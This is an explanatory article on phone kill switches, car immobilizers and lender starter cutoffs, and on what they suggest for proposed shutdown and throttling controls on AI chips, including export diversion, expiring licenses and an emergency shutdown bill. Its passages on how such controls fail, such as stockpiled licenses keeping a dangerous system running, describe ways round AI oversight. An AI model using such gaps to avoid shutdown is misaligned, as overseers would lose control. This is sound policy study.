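# What phone kill switches, car immobilizers and remote disablement teach about shutdown controls on AI chips

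## What is a built-in kill switch, and what kinds are there?

A built-in kill switch is a feature of a device that lets someone choose to disable it after it has been sold. The term comes from machinery such as lathes and motorboats, where a red button or clip-on cord lets the operator cut the power in an emergency. In consumer products, it now usually means a way to disable a device in someone else's possession. Phone owners use kill switches to disable stolen phones, car lenders use them when borrowers fall behind on payments, and some manufacturers can lock machines they sold years earlier.

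Researchers have also designed similar controls for the chips that run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The computer engineer Samar Ansari surveyed those designs in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) and classed off-switches for chips as technically plausible but without a working prototype. For now, most practical experience comes from phones and cars.

A kill switch seldom stops a device completely. Under California's phone-lock statute (2017), which the legislature passed in 2014, a locked phone can still call or text 911. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organization RAND that would cut a chip to 1% of its performance instead of turning it off.

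### Four questions that sort the kinds

Kill switches differ in who can trigger them, who holds the device at that moment, what happens when no signal arrives, and whether anyone can undo the effect.

The power to trigger a kill switch may belong to the owner, a phone network, a lender, the manufacturer or a public authority. California's statute gives it to the phone's authorized user, normally the owner. The phone must offer the lock during set-up, and only that user or someone the user picks may turn it off. A government agency that wants to use the lock to interrupt someone's service must follow a separate provision of state law. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, cited user control in August 2025 when it rejected kill switches in exported chips and dismissed the comparison with phones. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*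 reports the company's statement that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." Whether or not Nvidia's conclusion is right, user-controlled phone locks do differ from most proposed chip controls, which would let someone else overrule the buyer.

The holder, meaning whoever physically has the device, may be its owner, a borrower, a thief or a smuggler. A street thief has a stolen phone for a few hours or days and wants to sell it. A borrower with a car loan drives the car every day and has paid for part of it. The holder of an AI chip may be a company with engineers, laboratories and years to spend on defeating the switch, so a lock that stops a phone thief may not stop the company. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that work on chip security has mostly aimed to protect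 users from outsiders, whereas here the users could be the attackers.

What happens in the absence of a signal is the most technical of the four questions, and a good deal depends on it. A fail-open device runs until something tells it to stop. A fail-closed device stops when permission is missing. (The picture is a gate, not an electrical circuit, in which "open" would mean off.)

Blacklisting, which denies network service to stolen phones, is fail-open. Every phone has a 15-digit serial number, its IMEI, which it transmits when it connects to a mobile network. The network compares that number with a list of phones reported stolen (Farrell, 2015, *Preventing phone theft and robbery*). A phone that is not on the list connects as usual, and so does a listed phone in a country whose networks do not use the list. A car immobilizer is fail-closed. It keeps the engine off unless it recognizes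 a signal from an authorized key, so a thief gains nothing by blocking signals.

Starter cutoffs, which car lenders install so they can stop a borrower from starting the car, come in both kinds. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also calls them "kill switches". Some disable the car when the lender sends a remote command, so the car still starts if the command doesn't reach it. Others prevent the car from starting unless the borrower has entered a current code. After each payment, the lender generates a new code, the borrower types it into a small remote control, and the device resets itself to the next due date (Atta-Krah, 2016, *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust*).

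A phone's activation lock survives a factory reset and needs the owner's account to lift it. While the phone is running, the lock is fail-open, because an owner's order to disable the phone has to reach it. If a thief erases the phone to get around the lock, it becomes fail-closed. Set-up then cannot continue until an Apple server issues a certificate, according to Apple's *Activation Lock security*, and for a locked phone that requires the account details of the user who turned on the lock.

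The case for fail-closed designs is strong for AI chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, observes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. His design works like the dead man's switch on a locomotive, which stops the train unless the driver keeps hold of it. The chip starts with a usage allowance of zero, gains some with each valid license, loses some with each operation, and halts when nothing is left. This means a broken connection can also stop an honest user. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which would give the parties time to restore the link. But a decision to stop the chip might not take effect until the current license runs out, so longer licenses also allow longer delays in shutting it down.

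Most of these switches are reversible because people recover stolen phones and lenders make mistakes. California requires that owners be able to restore phones they get back. Farrell saw a weakness in this, because if software can unlock a phone for its owner, altered software might unlock it for a thief. Ansari describes a design for a permanent switch, in which a chip would blow microscopic fuses inside itself when it detected a physical intrusion. A reversible lock can also become permanent by accident or attack. Petrie notes that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licenses, chips that need those licenses would never run again.

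The table applies the four questions to the kill switches that come up most often.

| Kill switch | Who can trigger it | Who holds the device | When no signal arrives | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone activation lock | The owner | A thief, or someone who bought a stolen phone | Fail-open while the phone runs; fail-closed after a factory reset | Yes, with the owner's account |
| Phone blacklist | Mobile networks, after a theft report | A thief or a later buyer | Fail-open | Yes, by removing the IMEI from the list |
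| Car immobilizer | Nobody; it acts whenever the key is absent | A thief | Fail-closed | Yes, with the key |
| Lender's starter cutoff | The lender or its loan servicer | The borrower | Fail-closed with payment codes; fail-open with remote commands | Yes, after payment or with an emergency code |
| Maker's remote lock | The manufacturer | A customer, a thief or a reseller | Usually fail-open | Usually, by a second command |
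| Expiring chip license | Whoever issues the licenses, by not renewing | A data center operator or a smuggler | Fail-closed | Yes, with a new license |

The immobilizer is a borderline kill switch, because nobody decides whether to disable the car after it is sold. The table includes it as the clearest example of a lock that needs no outside signal.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

A lock on stolen phones can deter theft without ever disabling a phone anyone cares about, as long as thieves expect it to work. In crime-prevention terms, Farrell writes, blacklisting "denies the benefits" of the crime, because a phone that works nowhere is not worth stealing.

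Locks can deter theft even if they fail on some phones and are missing from others. Suppose, for illustration, that a working stolen phone sells for $300 and a locked one sells for $30 for its parts. If half the phones on the street have locks, the average theft brings in $165. If nine in ten have them, it brings in $57. Owners of unlocked phones benefit too, as long as thieves cannot tell which phones have locks. But deterrence works only on people who know about the lock and care about the resale price.

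Incapacitation means that the device actually stops when someone orders it to. (Criminologists use the word for putting offenders in prison; here it applies to the machine.) An emergency shutdown has to work this way because it must end something already under way, when it is too late to deter the holder from starting. Partial success is also much less useful here than in a phone lock, which would be doing well if it worked 90% of the time. If an order stops 90% of the chips in a cluster of 100,000, then 10,000 are still running, and Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more.

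Phone locks and emergency switches also differ in how people learn whether they work. Thieves test phone locks every day, and the results show up in crime figures and resale prices. An emergency switch may not get a real test until someone needs it, unless its operators rehearse.

### AI chips and why the United States restricts them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once. Training and running AI models consist mostly of these operations. The best known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centers, such as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

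Training a frontier AI model takes far more than one chip. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. A US order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single H100 would need over 3,000 years at full speed to do that many. A hundred thousand could do it in twelve days, or rather longer in practice, since no cluster runs at its peak. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as typical for a frontier developer. The chips sit together in data centers because they have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. Being close together may become less necessary with time. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections, though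 it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

All this makes chips unusually convenient to regulate. They are physical objects, and a handful of companies control the supply, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. High-end AI chips for data centers are also rare. In 2023 they made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, according to a figure O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a rule about them need not affect phones or washing machines.

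The United States uses this leverage mainly against China. Congress's own research staff, in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), put the policy down partly to concern about what AI chips could do for the military and computing capabilities of US adversaries. Sweeping restrictions came in October 2022, and a year later the government extended the license requirement to dozens of further countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China. (An export license is a government permit to ship goods. It has nothing to do with the digital license that a chip would read.)

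Export policy both loosened and tightened in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that in January the government began judging exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the best, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In November it tightened controls again, with an interim rule on sales to third-party data centers abroad and a license requirement for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to limit access by customers who rent time on chips in another country, which lets them use the chips without importing them.

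Enforcement is the weak point of export rules on AI chips. Diversion occurs when an exported chip ends up with a user or in a country that its export rules forbid. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes a reported case of diversion in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while officials may need years to uncover it and add it to their list of banned buyers. After export, neither the seller nor the government has a reliable way to know who has the chips.

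### Two aims for a switch on a chip

One possible use of a control on chips is to prevent diversion. A chip that stops or slows down in the wrong hands is worth less to a smuggler, much as a locked phone is worth less to a thief, so much of the control's effect on diversion could come from deterring smugglers.

The other is emergency shutdown of an AI system that has become dangerous. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Developers could meet the requirement without any special chip. In such an emergency, the chips may well be in the data center of a company that bought them legally. *Hardware Mechanisms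 to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that export limits don't help in that case, and that the chip needs to run at full speed normally and slow only on demand. The paper considers a switch for the whole chip too drastic for many threats, because it would also cut off unrelated work on the same machines.

One mechanism might serve both to disable smuggled chips and to shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposed that a regulator issue expiring licenses, refuse them for missing chips, and withhold them more widely if a frontier system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. One weakness he lists is that chip owners could stockpile licenses. A stockpile would only delay the shutdown of a smuggler's chips, since smugglers cannot easily get new licenses,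 but in an emergency a few weeks of saved licenses could be enough to keep the dangerous system running.

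## How did phone kill switches become compulsory, and how do they work?

Apple added an activation lock to iPhones in September 2013, nearly two years before any law required one. The first laws, in Minnesota and California, took effect in July 2015. By then most of the US phone industry had promised a similar lock nationwide. The laws therefore cannot explain Apple's lock, though they probably changed what its competitors sold.

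### From a campaign to a law

Prosecutors were the first to press phone makers for kill switches. By May 2013 San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, had asked Apple about one and come away "underwhelmed", according to MacRumors' *New York Attorney General Presses Apple and Google on Smartphone Thefts* (2013). New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, had just written to several phone makers to ask what they were doing about theft. On June 10 Apple (2013) announced Activation Lock, as one line in a long list of features for its next phone software, iOS 7. Three days later Gascón and Schneiderman launched Secure Our Smartphones, a campaign to make stolen phones worthless, which they co-chaired with London's mayor, Boris Johnson.

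The campaign itself can hardly have prompted the lock, which Apple had already announced. The prosecutors' earlier requests might have, but Apple gave no reason for adding it. The software came out on September 18, according to Apple's *iOS 7 With Completely Redesigned User Interface & Great New Features Available* (2013). It was a free update for the iPhone 4 and later models, so the lock reached phones that people already owned, which a law about new phones cannot do.

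In late 2013, the four big US mobile carriers refused to let Samsung preload a kill switch on its phones, RCR Wireless reported. Samsung put a Reactivation Lock on its Galaxy S5 the following April, but owners had to switch it on themselves. In a statement printed in Carrier Management (2014), Schneiderman and Gascón called this a step forward but objected that the lock was opt-in.

Meanwhile Mark Leno, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced a bill, SB 962, in February 2014. The first version, California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB962* (2014), covered all "advanced mobile communications devices" sold from January 2015. On April 15 CTIA, the wireless industry's trade body, responded with the Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment, whose signatories included Apple, Google, Samsung, Microsoft and the large carriers (CTIA (2014)). Nine days later, after hard lobbying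 by the industry, the bill failed in the state senate. The vote was 19–17 in favor, two votes short of passing (Los Angeles Times' *Mandate for ‘kill switches’ in smartphones fails in Calif. Senate* (2014)).

Leno then compromised by dropping tablets from the bill and moving its start date to July 2015, and the bill passed the senate 26–8 on May 8. Apple had offered further amendments that week, according to KQED. The companies' open resistance faded over the summer. A June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *SB 962* (2014), lists Huawei, Motorola, Nokia, Sprint and T-Mobile among the opponents. The August list in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 962* (2014) includes none of them, only business groups, a digital-rights organization and the League of California Cities. The governor signed the bill on August 25,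 according to Plural Policy's *SB 962* (2014).

Minnesota had already passed a less demanding law, the first by any state, which its governor signed on May 14, 2014. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241* requires new smartphones to have "antitheft functionality" or be able to download it, free of charge, but does not define the term. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) noted that a journalist at The Verge had called the law toothless and pointed out that it required no kill switch. The act is much stricter with dealers in used phones, who must record each seller's identification, film the seller's face and pay by mailed check or electronic transfer.

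### What California's law requires

California's statute applies to smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015, and sold in the state after that date. It defines a smartphone as a device that has a mobile operating system, runs apps, handles calls, texts, email and the web, and can use 4G networks or their successors. The law does not cover simple phones, laptops, tablets, e-readers, secondhand sales, or models introduced before 2015 that their makers could not reasonably re-engineer.

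The lock must be able to disable what the statute calls the phone's essential features, which are voice calls, texts and internet browsing, including apps. It does not have to disable emergency alerts, 911 or one emergency number chosen by the owner, because the statute does not count these as essential. Once enabled, the lock must keep working after a factory reset or a downgrade to older system software, and it must prevent anyone but an authorized user from reactivating the phone on a wireless network. Otherwise a thief could erase the phone and start again. A phone has to shut down only after the order has been "successfully communicated" to it, so a phone that never receives the order can keep running and still comply with the law.

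Anyone who knowingly sells a phone without the lock at retail faces a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. A chain that knowingly sold 10,000 such phones would risk $5 million to $25 million. Only public prosecutors can sue for the penalty. If hackers defeat the lock, the seller is liable only if the maker had already warned that no software patch or other remedy could fix the weakness.

| | CTIA's commitment | Minnesota's law | California's law |
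|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or signed | April 15, 2014 | May 14, 2014 | August 25, 2014 |
| Must the phone come with the lock? | No, a download is enough | No, a download is enough | Yes |
| Must the lock survive a factory reset? | As far as technically feasible | Not specified | Yes |
| Must set-up prompt the owner to turn it on? | No | No | Yes |
| Penalty | None stated | None stated for phones without a lock | $500 to $2,500 per phone |

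### The argument over defaults

The prompt at set-up was a large part of what California added. Apple and Samsung already had locks, but the prosecutors thought a lock that most owners never turned on would not discourage thieves. The California Assembly Committee compared the aim to herd immunity, for which 80% to 95% of a population may need a vaccine. The comparison is loose, because the average return from a theft falls steadily as more phones are locked, and there is a threshold only if thieves give up below some particular price. With the illustrative prices used earlier ($300 for a working stolen phone, $30 for a locked one), the average theft brings in $84 if 80% of phones have active locks and about $44 if 95% do.

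California's law requires a phone to prompt the user during set-up to enable the lock, and the user can decline. A question that everyone must answer should reach many more people than a setting they have to find in a menu. Some accounts describe the lock as on by default, which is stronger than the enacted text. Truthout, for example, reported that the law required the feature to be on when the owner activated the phone.

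Like the prosecutors, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the mandate, believed that people seldom change defaults. It warned legislators that "default settings are rarely changed" (EFF (2014)), though its letter gave no figures. The prosecutors saw this as the reason to have a default, but the foundation thought it meant the right to opt out would protect few people.

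The federal regulator also came to see adoption as the weak point. Tom Wheeler, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), asked the industry to revise its commitment, and CTIA announced an update to encourage wider use of the tools from July 2016, according to the Benton Institute's *CTIA and Participating Wireless Companies Announce New Effort to Help Consumers*. Wheeler (2016) said in *Chairman Wheeler Statement on Fulfillment of Smartphone Anti-Theft Commitment by CTIA* that anti-theft tools "only work if adopted widely".

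### Why one state's rule became the national standard

A company that missed the deadline would have lost access to the huge California market. It could have built a separate phone for the state, but that would have meant stocking and testing two versions of each model. Adding the lock to more phones cost little, because it is mostly software and a server. The law also covers phones shipped to California customers from shops elsewhere, so online retailers in other states needed phones that complied. Truthout also wrote that makers were unlikely to build California-only phones, so the switch might reach smartphones everywhere.

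The final law also forbids cities and counties to set their own requirements, including stricter ones. Two days before the senate vote, a San Francisco supervisor had proposed a kill-switch ordinance for the city. The League of California Cities supported the bill in the spring but opposed it by August, probably because of the ban on local rules.

It is harder to say how much of the national change came from the law, because the industry's own promise covered the whole country and took effect in the same month. CTIA (2015) declared the promise fulfilled on July 1, 2015, the day California's requirement began. But the industry had made that promise while the bill was pending, perhaps partly to keep it from passing.

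The best evidence that the laws mattered is the companies' own account, which suggests that the laws hurried Samsung and Microsoft more than Apple. Minnesota's act required companies to describe their anti-theft tools to the legislature by January 2015, and 17 of them did so in a *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*. Apple's lock was already on every device with iOS 7 or later. Samsung had its lock on most versions of one model and some of another, with more "to be added for compliance with state laws". Microsoft could lock a Windows phone remotely, but the lock would not yet survive a reset, and the company promised one that would by July.

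### What happens to a locked phone

Activation Lock ties a phone to its owner's Apple account when the owner signs in and turns on Find My, the service that locates lost devices. Anyone who then wants to turn off Find My, erase the phone or reactivate it needs the account's password or, in more recent versions, the phone's passcode.

If a thief takes the phone, the owner can sign in on another device and mark it as lost, which locks the screen and displays a message with a number to call. The thief may then erase the phone, hoping to make it usable again. It restarts and goes through the usual setup screens until the thief chooses a Wi-Fi network, when the server check described earlier brings up a request for the owner's account details. According to Apple's user guide, the owner's message stays on display even after the phone has been erased.

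Erasing the phone does not remove the lock, because Apple still has a record of who locked the phone. If the owner turned on Find My before the theft, they don't need to do anything afterward for the lock to work.

Other makers tried different designs. A BlackBerry could go into theft mode after ten wrong passwords, without any outside signal. Qualcomm, which makes phone processors, offered a design in which the hardware checked each lock command, so that tampering with the software would not lock or unlock the phone.

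### How blacklisting differs

Blacklisting relies on many more people. The victim must report the theft, and the victim's carrier must add the phone's IMEI to its list. Carriers then share their lists each day through a national register. An international database merges the national lists and sends the combined list to every participating network. If every step works, a stolen phone should be blocked on all of those networks the day after the theft.

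That database has existed since 1996. Yet according to a 2012 industry report cited by Farrell, only eight countries had connected all their networks to it, and 16 more were partly connected. The United States and Canada adopted blacklisting in 2013. Because coverage was so incomplete, stolen phones kept their value in much of the world.

Farrell found weak incentives at home too. An uninsured victim gains little from reporting a theft, although everyone benefits a bit if stolen phones stop working. In 2006 British carriers agreed to blacklist at least 80% of stolen handsets and to share the details within 48 hours. The industry evaluated its own performance and claimed success, but Farrell would have preferred an independent evaluation.

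An activation lock avoids most of this because a single company refuses the certificate wherever the thief tries to set up the phone, so the buyer's carrier doesn't have to cooperate. Blacklisting has the advantage that it can cover a phone of any make, even if the owner never turned on a lock. But it only cuts the phone off from mobile networks, so the phone can still run apps over Wi-Fi.

### Objections and replies

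Carriers said their main worry was hackers. In a filing to the FCC, CTIA argued that the message that kills a phone could not stay secret because every operator would know its format, and that attackers might use it to permanently disable phones, including those of police and defense officials (Computerworld). This was a fair criticism of a permanent switch that any operator could trigger. California instead required a reversible lock, and owners control Apple's version through their accounts. This reduces the danger, but someone who steals the account password can still lock the phone, and a break-in at the maker's servers could affect far more people.

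Gascón suspected the carriers of another motive, which was to protect their income from selling insurance against loss and theft. He said that emails between Samsung and a software developer suggested this, according to the ABA Journal, but the carriers denied it. Schneiderman and Gascón called for an industry-wide kill switch that owners would have to opt out of. By August 2014, Gascón's office said that makers of 97% of US smartphones had dropped their opposition while CTIA kept fighting, according to remarks collected by the Consumer Federation of California. That split is consistent with the insurance motive, but the makers may simply have dropped their opposition because they had won amendments and either had locks already or were about to.

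The Electronic Frontier Foundation instead complained that a legal mandate could entrench a weak design and discourage the dozens of independent security apps then on sale. "Technology is fast; the law is slow," it wrote in a blog post (EFF). The statute allows companies to offer other tools alongside the required lock, but an ordinary app is a poor substitute for that lock if a factory reset deletes it.

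Civil-liberties groups also feared misuse by the police. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that governments could use the switch to suppress protests (republished by Common Dreams, 2014). The fear stemmed from shutdowns of cell service during protests at BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. California had responded with a law on when officials may interrupt communications, and SB 962 makes any government request to use the phone lock subject to that law. Supporters could point to this as a safeguard, but the First Amendment Coalition noted that the foundation thought it made matters worse, because the earlier law set out a legal procedure for shutdowns and the new one would put the technical means in every phone. The foundation also complained that the bill did not say explicitly who could trigger the switch. The final text still only implies this, although it is clear about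 who may turn the lock off.

CTIA also warned, late in the debate, that an abuser could remotely disable a victim's phone. The victim could still call 911, but perhaps not a friend or a shelter. The statute gives control to the "authorized user" but never defines the term, so it is unclear who that is when one partner has set up both phones.

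## Did phone thefts fall because of kill switches?

Kill switches probably caused part of the fall in phone thefts, but how much is uncertain. Thefts of iPhones fell in several large cities after Apple released its activation lock in September 2013, and comparisons with other brands suggest that the lock caused some of the fall. Most of the figures come from officials who were campaigning for kill switches. There appears to be no strong causal study of phone locks, whereas researchers have studied car immobilizers more rigorously. Farrell, who reviewed the research on phone theft in 2015, knew of no evaluation of how earlier measures, such as lanyards and police raids on shops, had affected crime.

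### City police figures

The prosecutors' campaign, Secure Our Smartphones, published most of the early figures in June 2014 and February 2015. Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) reported that the February figures showed iPhone thefts down 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts down by half in London. In mid-2015 the Wall Street Journal compared iPhone thefts in four cities before and after September 2013 and found much less encouraging results, according to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*. The table also draws on counts that Gascón's office gave to SFBay, a local news site, and on The Register's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*.

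| City | Offense | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | iPhone thefts | First six months of the lock | −38% | Secure Our Smartphones |
| London | iPhone thefts | First six months of the lock | −24% | Secure Our Smartphones |
| New York | iPhone thefts | January to May 2014 | −17% | The Register |
| New York | Samsung phone thefts | January to May 2014 | +51% | The Register |
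| San Francisco | iPhone robberies | 2013 to 2014 | −40% (1,559 to 936) | SFBay |
| San Francisco | Robberies of other smartphones | 2013 to 2014 | −2% (809 to 792) | SFBay, by subtraction |
| Oakland | iPhone thefts | Before and after September 2013 | −11% | 9to5Mac |
| Austin | iPhone thefts | Before and after September 2013 | −17% | 9to5Mac |
| Seattle | iPhone thefts | Before and after September 2013 | +32% | 9to5Mac |
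| San Francisco | All smartphone robberies | 2013 to 2016 | −50% | The Register |

Sources give different periods for San Francisco's 40% fall. Fortune gives the 12 months after Apple added the lock, while SC Magazine's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch* gives January 2013 to December 2014. The counts for calendar 2013 and 2014 also show a 40% fall, so the campaign probably compared whole years. If so, the "before" year includes more than three months when iPhones already had the lock, which would tend to make the fall look smaller.

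The variation between cities is a bigger problem. Apple released the software everywhere at once, yet iPhone thefts fell by 40% in one city and rose by 32% in another. Local causes, such as policing or the number of people carrying iPhones, can evidently move a city's count by tens of percentage points, so a large fall in any single city is weak evidence that the lock worked. Some of the early falls also didn't last. DeGrasse reports in *Does the kill switch work?* that by mid-2015 monthly iPhone thefts in Austin and Seattle were back to roughly their September 2013 level, though they were still well down in San Francisco and Oakland.

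Gascón suggested that thieves kept stealing iPhones because older ones did not have the lock on by default and locked phones still had some value as parts. Both points are plausible, but they apply to San Francisco as much as to Seattle, so they cannot explain the difference. Four cities are also a small sample. Police in Chicago and Washington reported double-digit drops in early 2014, according to the Benton Institute's *Smartphone thefts are dropping; here's why*, but did not attribute them to Apple's lock.

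Police counts also depend on what victims report. Victims who can lock a stolen phone from home might not bother to call the police, but those who can see its location on a map might be more willing to. Some owners file false reports because they want an insurer to pay for an upgrade. It is unclear whether the lock raised or lowered reported thefts relative to actual ones.

### Comparing brands

Comparing Apple with other brands removes some of these problems, because a citywide change in policing or reporting should affect every make of phone. In New York, thefts of Apple devices fell 17% in early 2014 while thefts of Samsung devices rose 51%. Samsung had offered its own lock since 2013, but only on a few models. Apple thefts fell by about 45% relative to Samsung thefts, which a general decline in crime would not produce.

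But the 45% overstates how much crime the lock prevented if thieves switched brands, which criminologists call displacement. A thief who takes a Samsung instead of an iPhone lowers one count and raises the other, so the gap between brands widens by two thefts while the total stays the same. If New York's thieves had been taking three Apple devices for every Samsung, a 17% fall in Apple thefts and a 51% rise in Samsung thefts would cancel out exactly. Samsung thefts may also have risen because more New Yorkers owned Samsung phones. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

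San Francisco's counts are arguably better evidence that the lock reduced crime overall. Robbers took 640 fewer smartphones in 2014 than in 2013, and iPhones accounted for 623 of that drop. Robberies of other phones barely changed, so there is no sign of a large shift to other brands or of a general decline in phone robbery. The two could have offset each other, though, if robberies of all phones were falling anyway and some robbers switched from iPhones to other brands.

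### The London study

The closest thing to a causal estimate comes from London. The Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014), written with a research group called the Behavioural Insights Team, uses police records of phone thefts from August 1, 2012 to January 5, 2014. It applies regression discontinuity, which here means estimating the trend in thefts before and after the release of iOS 7, the software that contained Apple's lock, and looking for a break at that date.

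Thefts of iPhones rose slightly at first, as usually happens when new models come out, and then fell faster than the earlier trend predicted. By early January, between 3 and 15 fewer iPhones were being stolen each day than that trend predicted, a difference that was statistically significant at the 95% level. Thefts of other phones showed no similar pattern. Police intelligence also suggested that the black-market price of stolen iPhones had dropped, as one would expect if the lock was putting off buyers.

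But the effect was small. Victims reported almost 100,000 phone thefts to London's police in 2013, or about 270 a day, and a little over half of the stolen phones were iPhones. A fall of 3 to 15 a day is therefore roughly 2% to 11% of iPhone thefts, well below the 24% that the campaign reported for the lock's first six months. The effect may have grown later, as more owners turned on the lock and more thieves learned about it, but the data cover less than four months after the release.

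Apple launched two new iPhones at the same time as iOS 7, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the lock from the usual rise and fall in thefts around a launch. Its short window also ends just after Christmas, and in later data the Behavioural Insights Team found a large seasonal fall in phone thefts at that time of year. The comparison with other brands helps account for this, since a seasonal fall should affect them too. It should also help account for Operation Ringtone, a police crackdown that began in February 2013 with extra patrols and checks on secondhand dealers, unless the police focused on iPhones.

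The Home Office also tried to account for how many phones of each model were in use. Mobile networks would not share those figures, so the researchers estimated them from thefts in which the thief probably hadn't chosen the phone, such as the theft of a handbag with a phone inside. They then compared each model's share of those thefts with its share of thefts in which the thief could have chosen it, such as snatches from the hand. Thieves targeted the iPhone 5 most, followed by the iPhone 5C and 5S, the two models that Apple launched alongside the lock. Merely making a lock available therefore did not immediately deter thieves.

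By 2015, an HTC had become the most targeted phone, followed by seven Apple and Samsung models. Total reported phone thefts were about 20% lower than in 2014. Some thieves may well have switched to other makes, but too few to keep the total from falling.

### National estimates

A household survey in England and Wales avoids two weaknesses of the city counts. It includes thefts that victims didn't report to the police, and it measures the percentage of phone owners who had a phone stolen, so growth in ownership does not inflate the result. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimated that 1.2% of owners had a phone stolen in the year before their interview in the 2014/15 survey, down from 1.7% in 2013/14, a fall of 246,000 victims. The ONS thought better phone security might explain part of the fall.

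Yet the same percentage fell almost as much, from 2.1% to 1.7%, between the 2008/09 and 2009/10 surveys, years before Apple's lock. The ONS did not know why, though it noted that British networks had promised in 2006 to blacklist stolen phones faster. Other thefts of personal property also fell in 2014/15, which suggests a broader cause. National police data cannot show whether kill switches caused the fall, because the ONS has no police count of how many thefts from the person involved a phone.

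The most widely quoted national estimates for the United States are weaker. Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) estimated from surveys that thieves stole about 3.1 million phones in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, a fall of nearly a third. Consumer Reports warned that it had used slightly different methods in the two surveys, which could account for some of the drop.

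The estimates for lost phones make that warning more serious. Americans lost 1.4 million smartphones in 2013, according to Consumer Reports figures that Farrell quotes, and 3.1 million in 2014, so the total of stolen and lost phones rose from 4.5 million to 5.2 million. People often can't tell whether a missing phone was lost or stolen, so a small change in the survey might have moved many phones from one category to the other. The 2012 estimate was 1.6 million stolen phones, which would mean thefts nearly doubled in one year and then fell by a third in the next.

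### Bad numbers behind the law

Some of the evidence for California's law was worse. The bill stated that 113 smartphones were lost or stolen in the United States every minute. In Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research*, Marshall Honorof calculated that this would be nearly 60 million phones a year, enough for 44% of American smartphone owners to lose one. That is more than ten times the Consumer Reports total for 2013. Honorof traced the 113 figure to an infographic by a company that sold phone insurance. The company had pointed to a study by the security firm Lookout, whose figures came to about 17 phones a minute among its users worldwide, including phones that were only mislaid.

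The bill also cited a 12% rise in smartphone thefts in Los Angeles in 2012. Honorof pointed out that the share of American adults with a smartphone grew from 33% to 45%, or by 36%, over about the same time. If ownership in Los Angeles grew at the national rate, thefts per owner fell by about 18%. These errors exaggerated the problem, but they don't affect whether a lock reduces theft. Honorof thought the law was good in theory.

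Another popular number, a saving of $3.4 billion a year for consumers, was a forecast. William Duckworth, a statistician at Creighton University, produced it from theft estimates and a survey of 1,200 smartphone owners, according to the university's *Study shows kill switch in mobile phones could save consumers* (2014). He counted as savings all of the $1.1 billion that Americans spent each year on replacing stolen phones, which assumes theft would stop altogether. The other $2.3 billion would come from owners switching to cheaper insurance. In an economic model by Galiani and Jaitman, making goods stop working once they are stolen is likely to increase welfare, but this result does not show how much phone theft any actual lock prevented.

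### The technology or the law?

In July 2017 Gascón announced that smartphone robberies in San Francisco had fallen by 50% since 2013, and by 22% between 2015 and 2016. Officials credited the state's kill-switch law (Hollyfield 2017, *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law*). But the law applied only to phones made from July 2015 onward. If the city counted robberies the same way throughout, there were 2,368 in 2013, 1,728 in 2014, about 1,520 in 2015 and about 1,180 in 2016. More than half of the fall therefore came before 2015. The legal requirement could not have caused that part, but Apple's lock could have, and so could the expectation of a law if it led other makers to add kill switches sooner.

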